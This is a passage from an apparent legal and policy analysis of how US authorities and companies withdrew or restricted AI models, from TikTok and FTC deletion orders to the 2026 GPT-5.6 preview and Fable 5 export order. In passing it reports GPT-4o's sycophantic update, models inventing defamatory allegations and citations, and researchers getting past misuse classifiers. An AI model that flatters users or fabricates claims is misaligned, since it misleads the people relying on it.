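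TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but held that Congress had a good enough reason. They reasoned that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over data on some 170 million Americans, and that a forced sale would address that danger without banning anyone's opinions. They stressed that their ruling was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and foreign control.

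TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of 18 January. It returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google waited until 13 February to put the app back in their stores, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be liable.

Their caution made sense, because Trump's promise did not repeal the law and a later administration might have tried to collect the penalties. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified that a sale was well under way, but Trump's first delay did not rely on that provision. He kept extending the delay until a sale to a mostly American-led group of investors closed in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20%.

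An order's legal strength is a poor guide to how long users will lose a product, because that also depends on whether officials want to enforce it. The law against TikTok, which Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld, kept the app offline for less than a day, while Lutnick's letter, which no court ever examined, kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

### Orders to delete algorithms

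The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has gone further than withdrawal by requiring companies to destroy models. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices and enforces a children's privacy law. It reasons that a company that trains a model on wrongly obtained data still profits after deleting the data, because the model retains what it learned from them. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a fraudster hand over the proceeds.

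Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, settled with the FTC in January 2021. According to the agency, the company had misled users about when it would apply face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It had also used users' photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. Everalbum agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those users' facial data, as well as the data itself.

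In March 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app called Kurbo. The agency alleged that the app had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the children's data and any algorithms derived from it.

The December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closer to an objection to an AI system's behaviour. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the photos it had collected and any models built from them.

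These were small, specialised systems, not frontier models. The companies agreed to the terms, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. The agency had issued a similar order without a settlement in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but the company was bankrupt and did not defend itself.

Everalbum had to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data. If an order applied the same wording to a general-purpose frontier model, the developer could have to delete the entire model over a small share of unlawful training data. Unlike Anthropic, which restored Fable 5, the developer would then have to train a new model. It would almost certainly go to court, where it could argue that destroying the model was out of proportion to the violation.

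### What these cases lend to an order against a frontier model

A government could cite the Kaspersky and TikTok cases to argue that it may take popular software away from Americans on national-security grounds before anyone has proved actual harm. The cases are much weaker support for withdrawing a model like Fable 5, because both bans depended on who controlled the product. Commerce wrote that Kaspersky's effectiveness against viruses was irrelevant because the risk came from Russia's power over the company. By contrast, officials objected mainly to what Fable 5 could do, and they distrusted its safeguards and some of its possible users.

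The FTC can issue orders against American companies, but only to remedy a violation. It would have little basis for an order against a developer that trained its model lawfully and described it honestly, however dangerous the model was. The agency might argue that releasing a model with weak safeguards is itself an unfair practice. The Rite Aid case offers some support for that argument, though the company's system had already hurt identifiable customers.

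None of these powers would have let Lutnick impose a binding restriction on an American company within hours, as he did on 12 June. He used export control law, through the same kind of is-informed letter that BIS had earlier used to restrict sales of advanced chips. Defense Distributed is therefore the best American forerunner. An American publisher offered a lawful product, officials feared what foreigners might do with it, and one letter led to its withdrawal for everyone. But Defense Distributed gave its users complete files to keep, while Anthropic's customers got only answers. Even for the files, none of the three appeals courts that heard the gun cases decided whether putting them online was an export.

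## The US request to limit GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the same administration got OpenAI to restrict the launch of its best model through a request, not an order. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 models at first only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI did so on 26 June 2026, but said openly that it would have preferred a normal launch. It released the models to everyone on 9 July.

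### From the request to the preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to around 20 companies.

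The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advise the president and do not license products. Altman also discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

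OpenAI's own assessment was milder. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. That kept Sol below the "critical" level in OpenAI's risk framework. But the same post gives the officials some support. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic shared with selected partners in April, while writing only about a third as much text.

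Altman told staff about the limited release on 24 June. In a memo the next day, which The Information obtained, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". When the preview opened on Friday, he posted that it was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI had agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

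Axios described the GPT-5.6 request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. That may be true, but earlier private requests could have gone unreported. This one became public largely because people inside the company talked to reporters.

### How customers got access

OpenAI drew up a list of companies, sent it to the government and got feedback. Its executives described the procedure to reporters that Friday but said they couldn't share how officials judged the companies, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Approved customers could use the models through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Quartz (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the models were also available through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

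Altman told OpenAI's staff that government officials were approving customers one at a time. OpenAI's public blog post used softer language, saying only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. That could mean officials merely received a list, but then Altman would have had no reason to tell employees that officials were approving customers.

OpenAI planned to add customers the following week, including some international partners, while Anthropic needed a licence to serve almost any foreigner. After Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5 that same Friday, both companies were serving short lists of customers acceptable to the government, but only Anthropic faced prosecution if it served anyone else.

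The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three versions would launch that Thursday. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

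The extra two weeks may have made GPT-5.6 safer, but outsiders have little way to check. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Did OpenAI need permission?

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary, pointing to the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June.

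The official was probably right about the law. No one has reported that Commerce required a licence for GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could apparently have launched it to the public on 26 June without breaking a rule. The claim that the decision rested entirely with the company is much harder to believe, because OpenAI had changed the timing and scope of its release at the government's request. Lutnick had also used similar language to the journalist's "approval" a week earlier, when he wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

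### The executive order of 2 June

Section 3 of Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models. He gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other offices.

One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework that let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

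Under the order, the government review of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model "to other trusted partners". Press reports usually describe it as a review before release, which can sound like public release. A developer that used the full 30 days and then ran a preview like OpenAI's would keep the public waiting longer than a month.

Trump also added a clause that bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. The clause does not affect any power officials have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. It is therefore narrower than a ban on such requirements, which is how the White House official treated it. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

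Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement on Fable 5 ten days later without violating the order's text. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the order. They do contradict the impression the clause gives. But if OpenAI had refused the request in June and Commerce had sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received, OpenAI could not have relied on that clause.

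Four days before the order against Anthropic, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that the executive order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The GPT-5.6 preview supports that criticism. OpenAI's executives said no voluntary framework existed yet, so officials were helping to choose trusted partners before anyone had written the rules for choosing them.

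### When a request becomes coercion

American officials may ask a company to do something and argue for it, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to make the company suppress speech. Three Supreme Court decisions help show when persuasion becomes coercion and who can sue.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued. The state argued that the commission could not punish anyone and that the distributor could have ignored it. The court ruled 8–1 for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats"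 of prosecution from public officers.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to go easy on unrelated violations at the insurance market Lloyd's of London if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. The justices asked whether the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

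In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of them could sue for an order against the officials. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had often started before the officials got involved, so the users could not trace the harm to a particular official's demand. They also had not shown that the harm was likely to recur. The majority did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

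#### Applying these cases to OpenAI

Reporters learned of the GPT-5.6 request from unnamed sources and Altman's memo, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. OpenAI described its dealings with officials as voluntary, and it had begun working with them on the release before Anthropic's models went offline. On these facts alone, OpenAI appears to have agreed to a request it disliked.

The context makes OpenAI's choice look less free. Anthropic had left a request unmet on 12 June and faced a threat of prosecution within hours, and Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI received its request. Lutnick took part in both dealings and hardly needed to tell Altman what the government could do. OpenAI had just seen the government follow through against a competitor, while the Rhode Island distributor had to guess whether the commission would.

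OpenAI's description of the arrangement as voluntary doesn't prove much, because a company under pressure from a regulator has good reason not to accuse it of coercion. But a court would probably want evidence that officials had used the Anthropic order as a warning to OpenAI. Almost any company knows that the government can hurt it, and if that knowledge were enough to prove coercion, almost any government request would count as coercive.

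A customer left off the list would be more likely to sue than OpenAI. The customer could also show who caused the delay more easily than the users in *Murthy* could, because Altman had publicly said that the open launch was cancelled at the government's request. But the delay lasted 13 days, so a customer asking a judge to stop it would have run out of time, and would then have had to show that officials were likely to do the same again.

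The larger obstacle is that all three cases are about speech. The Rhode Island commission objected to the books' content, while the officials in 2026 were worried about hacking and seem not to have objected to any opinion GPT-5.6 might express. The courts have not settled whether a model's output is its developer's speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the weights are. A free-speech claim over GPT-5.6 would therefore probably have failed even if OpenAI had felt forced to comply.

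A successful claim would not turn the request into a precedent for an order either, because a ruling that officials had used unlawful pressure would not show that the government has a lawful power to hold back a model.

### The unpublished framework

The 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. Two days later, an official said it had been ready on time, but the White House would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Trump had ordered that the benchmarking process be classified but had not classified the framework, so the White House chose to keep it secret. The official said that an unclassified document was not necessarily one "we are going to broadcast".

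On 4 August the White House showed the framework to more than ten companies. People briefed on the meetings described several of its terms in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either.
- It leaves out models with open weights, and restricts nothing about them after release.
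- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment. Only some employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of government share the review, with no single office in charge.

The framework excludes open models, which is a large gap. Nobody can realistically recall published weights, so the period before release matters most for these models. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models. Moonshot and Alibaba would presumably not volunteer their models to Washington, but American developers of open models might have.

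Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, and a month later they were still working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). They still had no definition of a covered model. One source described the government's position as "you know when you're making" a new frontier model. Companies that were not invited knew even less, and Semafor reported that people in the industry worried these companies might stay out of the reviews as a result.

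The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### "De facto licensing"

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had argued in August that the framework was voluntary "in name only". He said the president now in effect sets the standards for frontier models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them, without a statute from Congress. He wrote that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. He described the order against Anthropic as an "implicit threat" to every other developer.

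Conner worries most about favouritism. He wrote that because the terms are secret, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

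Critics on the right use much the same label. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called it "informal" licensing. The article also noted that, on its first day in office, the same administration had scrapped a Biden-era requirement to submit safety tests.

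Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, its developer has no real room to decline. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported her comments for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, along with a letter in which five Democratic senators asked the White House for its testing standards and its grounds for restricting Anthropic.

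The administration's main answer, unchanged since July, is that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release a model. In September an official told Axios only that the White House was still working with the industry to put the framework into practice. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the secrecy was "baffling", and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

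"De facto licensing" fairly describes how a cautious company now has to behave. OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, and Anthropic's experience suggested what might happen otherwise. But the term makes the arrangement sound more settled than it is. A licence permits its holder to sell the product. Anthropic says it had approval to release its models, yet it received an order three days later. No developer is known to have defied a request to limit a launch, so nobody knows how the government would respond.

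### Later requests

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies". The request concerned a foreign government's early access and did not take any model away from ordinary users. It suggests an answer to one of Conner's questions, at least in practice, since officials wanted to review the models before an ally did.

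On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies still had no published rule for when they could release a model.

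CAISI, the testing centre, also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and by November officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a model's testers answer to the people who decide whether to ask for a delay, its developer will find it harder to argue that the delay is unnecessary.

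GPT-5.6 remains the clearest case of a company limiting a public launch because US officials asked it to. OpenAI also slowed and staggered the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributed the delay to the company's own finding about the model's hacking ability.

### Why the request is not a precedent

The request meets two of the five conditions. It targeted named models, and Sol was a frontier model.

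The US request does not meet the condition about binding force, because officials issued no known order and stated no penalty. One could reasonably call the request compulsory in practice if the Anthropic order left OpenAI with no choice. But the legal threat was in the letter sent to Anthropic, which covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The public also had no access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so there was nothing to withdraw. Some people had been testing it privately. One of them, Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, later wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access, but he did not say why he had lost it. Even if the request was the reason, he lost a private trial of an unfinished product, and OpenAI's ordinary customers could still use GPT-5.5.

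No released model went offline, so the request doesn't meet the last condition either. The request did cause the delay. Altman had said OpenAI was planning an open launch until the government intervened, and the company had no evident reason of its own to let officials approve its customers. However, OpenAI wrote in its announcement that uncertainty about the model's abilities was one reason for a phased release, which suggests it might have been cautious without being asked.

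## Models that companies pulled or held back themselves

AI companies were withdrawing and delaying models on their own initiative long before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Sometimes a product had embarrassed them within days of its launch, and sometimes they feared what people would do with it. Customers may find it hard to tell a voluntary decision from a government order, since the model is unavailable either way. But a company that acts voluntarily can still decide whether to offer the model, a freedom Anthropic lost on 12 June 2026.

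### Galactica and the flattering GPT-4o

Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works, on 15 November 2022. A free web demo let anyone ask it for a literature review or an encyclopedia article. Scientists quickly got it to produce fluent nonsense, some of it with invented citations, and Meta took the demo down on its third day. The criticism came from researchers, not a regulator. Users had had little time to depend on the demo, and researchers could still download the weights. Meta was free to restore the demo but never did.

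In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. This affected far more people, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April, made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI went ahead because the results of formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

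Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which softened the behaviour without replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users lost an update that was a few days old, and ChatGPT kept working throughout. OpenAI could remove the update, or bring it back, without anyone's permission.

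### A senator's letter about Gemma

Google's removal of Gemma is a less clear-cut case because a politician had demanded it. Gemma is a family of fairly small models whose weights Google publishes. Until the end of October 2025, developers could also try the models in their browsers through Google's AI Studio site.

On 29 October, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on "jawboning", the practice of officials informally pressuring technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained there that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against a conservative activist. She then learned that Gemma would also make up an allegation about her, with links to news articles that did not exist.

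Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the next day. She asked how this had happened and what Google would do about it, and set a deadline of 6 November for a written answer. She also repeated her demand from the hearing: "Shut it down until you can control it." She called Gemma's answer defamation but did not threaten a penalty if Google left the model up, and a single senator has no power to order a company to withdraw a product.

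Blackburn published the letter on Friday 31 October. Hours later Google announced that it was taking Gemma off AI Studio, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. VentureBeat reported that Google said it wanted "to prevent confusion", because AI Studio was a tool for developers. The announcement did not directly mention the senator's complaint.

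The letter very likely prompted the removal. The evidence is the timing and Google's later reply to Senator Marsha Blackburn. Her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) reports that Google told her removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough to reduce the risk. Google would hardly have offered the removal as an answer to her complaint if the two were unrelated. Google may also have feared a defamation suit from one of the people Gemma had made allegations about.

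Google did much less than Blackburn had asked for. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and copies they had already downloaded kept working. On 21 November she wrote again, complaining that the model "has not been contained", and told Google to shut its AI models down completely, which it did not do. The Next Web (2026) reported that by 2 April 2026, AI Studio was offering models from a newer generation, Gemma 4.

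Political pressure can get a model taken off a website in an afternoon without any binding act, at least when complying does the company little harm. Removing Gemma from AI Studio hardly hurt Google, since serious developers had other ways to reach the model. Shutting down every model would have done Google enormous harm, and it could ignore that demand because Blackburn could not penalize it. In June 2026 Anthropic also refused a request that would have been expensive to meet, but the officials who had made it could follow up with an order the same afternoon.

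### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Companies have also kept finished models from the public. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text much more convincingly than earlier models. The company published a small version and held back the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

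OpenAI held the model back for nine months, and the public had never had access to it before then. The company could have released it at any time, but it could not have undone the release because it was publishing the weights.

Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, advertising the model's dangers while withholding it from nearly everyone. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the launch as coming "right out of OpenAI's early playbook". The comparison is fair as to method, but Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019.

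Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers fixed both. These examples are hard to dismiss as marketing, although the announcement surely helped promote the company too.

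Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It later invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good. It said it was discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials, but it presented the restriction as its own decision and mentioned no instruction from them.

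Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but nine weeks later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. The Mythos line has fewer safeguards, and its current version is still available only to vetted security and life-science organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic can widen or narrow these programmes itself, which it could not do with Mythos 5 in June.

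### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced several further restraints. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called them "voluntary and unilateral". Some news reports confused two of them.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei, the company's CEO, said he wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and he would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

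The second is a pause in releases. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Amazon's researchers had got past the same kind of filter in June. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage but treats the six weeks as the length of the release delay. Amodei gave no length for the pause, only the condition that the classifiers improve. He added that Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

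Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay left the current Claude models available. The release pause also covers only new models. Some customers will get a better model later than they would have, but outsiders cannot say how much later because Anthropic had not published the original launch dates.

It is also hard to say how much the restraint hurt Anthropic. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But investors seemed unworried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the newly listed shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic also had reason to want good news about safety, since it had been called an unsafe company in a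 public statement less than two weeks before the announcement.

### How an order differs in practice

| | A company's own decision | The order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end it? | The company | The Commerce Department |
| What happens if the company keeps the model online? | No penalty for that alone | Possible criminal and civil penalties |
| Who hears the reasons? | Whoever the company chooses to tell | Anthropic, in a letter with few details that reporters later obtained |
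| Can customers sue the state? | There is no official act to challenge | Legion LegalTech did, then dropped the case |
| Must rivals do the same? | No | No |

A company can end its own pause when it chooses, which is convenient for customers but makes the pause less dependable. Anthropic decides what standard its classifiers must reach and whether they have reached it. If a competitor launches something much better in January, Anthropic can decide that the classifiers are now good enough without anyone outside agreeing. In June, by contrast, Anthropic built a new classifier and still had to persuade Lutnick before it could bring Fable 5 back. People who distrust AI companies will see this need for official approval as the main advantage of an order, while those who distrust the officials will see it as the main danger.

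Even without a penalty, a company faces some constraints. OpenAI would have lost users' trust by keeping the flattering update, and Google might have faced a defamation claim. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so it could be liable to investors if it announced a pause that it was not observing. But it would be liable for the false statement, and could still announce tomorrow that the pause is over and launch a model.

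Companies that withdraw a model voluntarily do not always explain the decision better than governments that order a withdrawal. OpenAI published two posts about GPT-4o within about a week and admitted that it had overruled its own testers, which is much more than Lutnick told anyone about Fable 5. But Google gave about as little explanation as he did when it removed Gemma. Official orders can also be specific, as when the Italian privacy authority set out four complaints against ChatGPT in 2023. Companies can choose to give no reasons, but a judge may ask an official for them if a case gets that far.

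Customers have little recourse when a company acts alone. They can switch to a competitor or turn to their contract, but the contract will often let the provider change or discontinue a model. A Gemma user who wanted to hold the government responsible would have had to show that Blackburn's letter was coercive rather than merely persuasive. Legion did not have to show this in June because the government had issued an order.

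Company withdrawals and government orders differ least in their effect on rivals. Meta's withdrawal of Galactica did not bind other companies, and less than two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also made things up. Lutnick's letter likewise bound only Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online throughout June. However, a government could write a rule for every developer within its reach, which Anthropic cannot do.

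Amodei hopes competitors will copy responsible companies to attract staff and customers. He evidently doesn't think this is enough, because he also wants Congress to pass a law covering the whole industry. Such a law would still leave out developers abroad. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

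### Why none of them is a precedent

All six cases fail the condition about binding force, because no authority ordered Meta, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to act and no rule required them to. GPT-2, Mythos Preview and the November pause also fail the condition about existing users, because the public never had the models in question. Gemma also fails the condition about frontier status, because Google's own Gemini models were much stronger.

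Google chose to remove Gemma from one website after a complaint from Washington. Officials might be more tempted to cite this case than any other, but Google's choice does not give them the power to compel another company to withdraw a model.

The cases show that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly. OpenAI replaced a model used by a large part of ChatGPT's audience in about a day, and it took that long partly because the company was keeping the service stable during the change. Switching a model off is faster, as Anthropic found in June. A developer that received an order would therefore struggle to argue that it needed weeks to comply. It could still argue that complying that quickly would hurt customers who had built the model into their own systems.

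Google could remove Gemma from AI Studio just as quickly, because it ran the site. It had no more control over downloaded copies than DeepSeek has over copies of R1. By April 2026, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, according to Google's *Gemma 4*. The same developer may have downloaded Gemma many times, so the number of people holding a copy is surely much lower.

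## The legal basis of the June 2026 order and its weak points

An official needs legal authority to force a company to withdraw a model, and Howard Lutnick's order of 12 June 2026 relied on export control law. That law gave him a good basis for controlling the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a much weaker one for restricting people from sending the models questions and reading the answers, which was how nearly all users used them.

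### From the statute to the letter

Lutnick's authority starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the act gives the president broad power over exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date.

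The Commerce Department uses this power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations apply to goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to make or use something. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, almost any such item in the United States is "subject to the EAR". Most items can still go to most countries without a licence. An exporter normally needs one only if BIS has put the item on its Commerce Control List and the destination is restricted, or if the buyer or intended use raises concern.

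BIS can use an is-informed letter, like the one Lutnick sent, to require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, whether or not the item is on the Commerce Control List. This power was essential in June because BIS was not enforcing any list entry that covered Fable 5. Anyone who wilfully violates the licence requirement risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

BIS had already used these letters to restrict AI hardware. In August 2022 it told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China or Russia its A100 and H100 chips, which developers use to train AI models. Nvidia's competitor AMD received a similar notice. Six weeks later BIS issued a public rule for the whole industry. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, needed a licence too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result.

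Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that such letters are often a first step towards broader public restrictions, and that only the breadth of the June letter is unprecedented. The chip letters covered physical products shipped to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every country and a model that customers used without receiving a copy.

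### The two provisions Lutnick cited

#### Emerging technology

The first provision is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA. Congress wrote it while reforming the rules on foreign investment, because foreign companies could acquire important new technology before anyone had put it on a control list. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that reviewing investments alone would have burdened harmless deals and missed the same technology when a company simply sold it. Congress instead required Commerce to do more to find and control such technologies.

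Paragraph (b)(1) allows "interim controls", and Congress gave an example: "by informing a person that a license is required for export". That describes an is-informed letter almost exactly. But the U.S. Code limits this power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires an identification process in which several departments consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work. The process must include a period for public comment.

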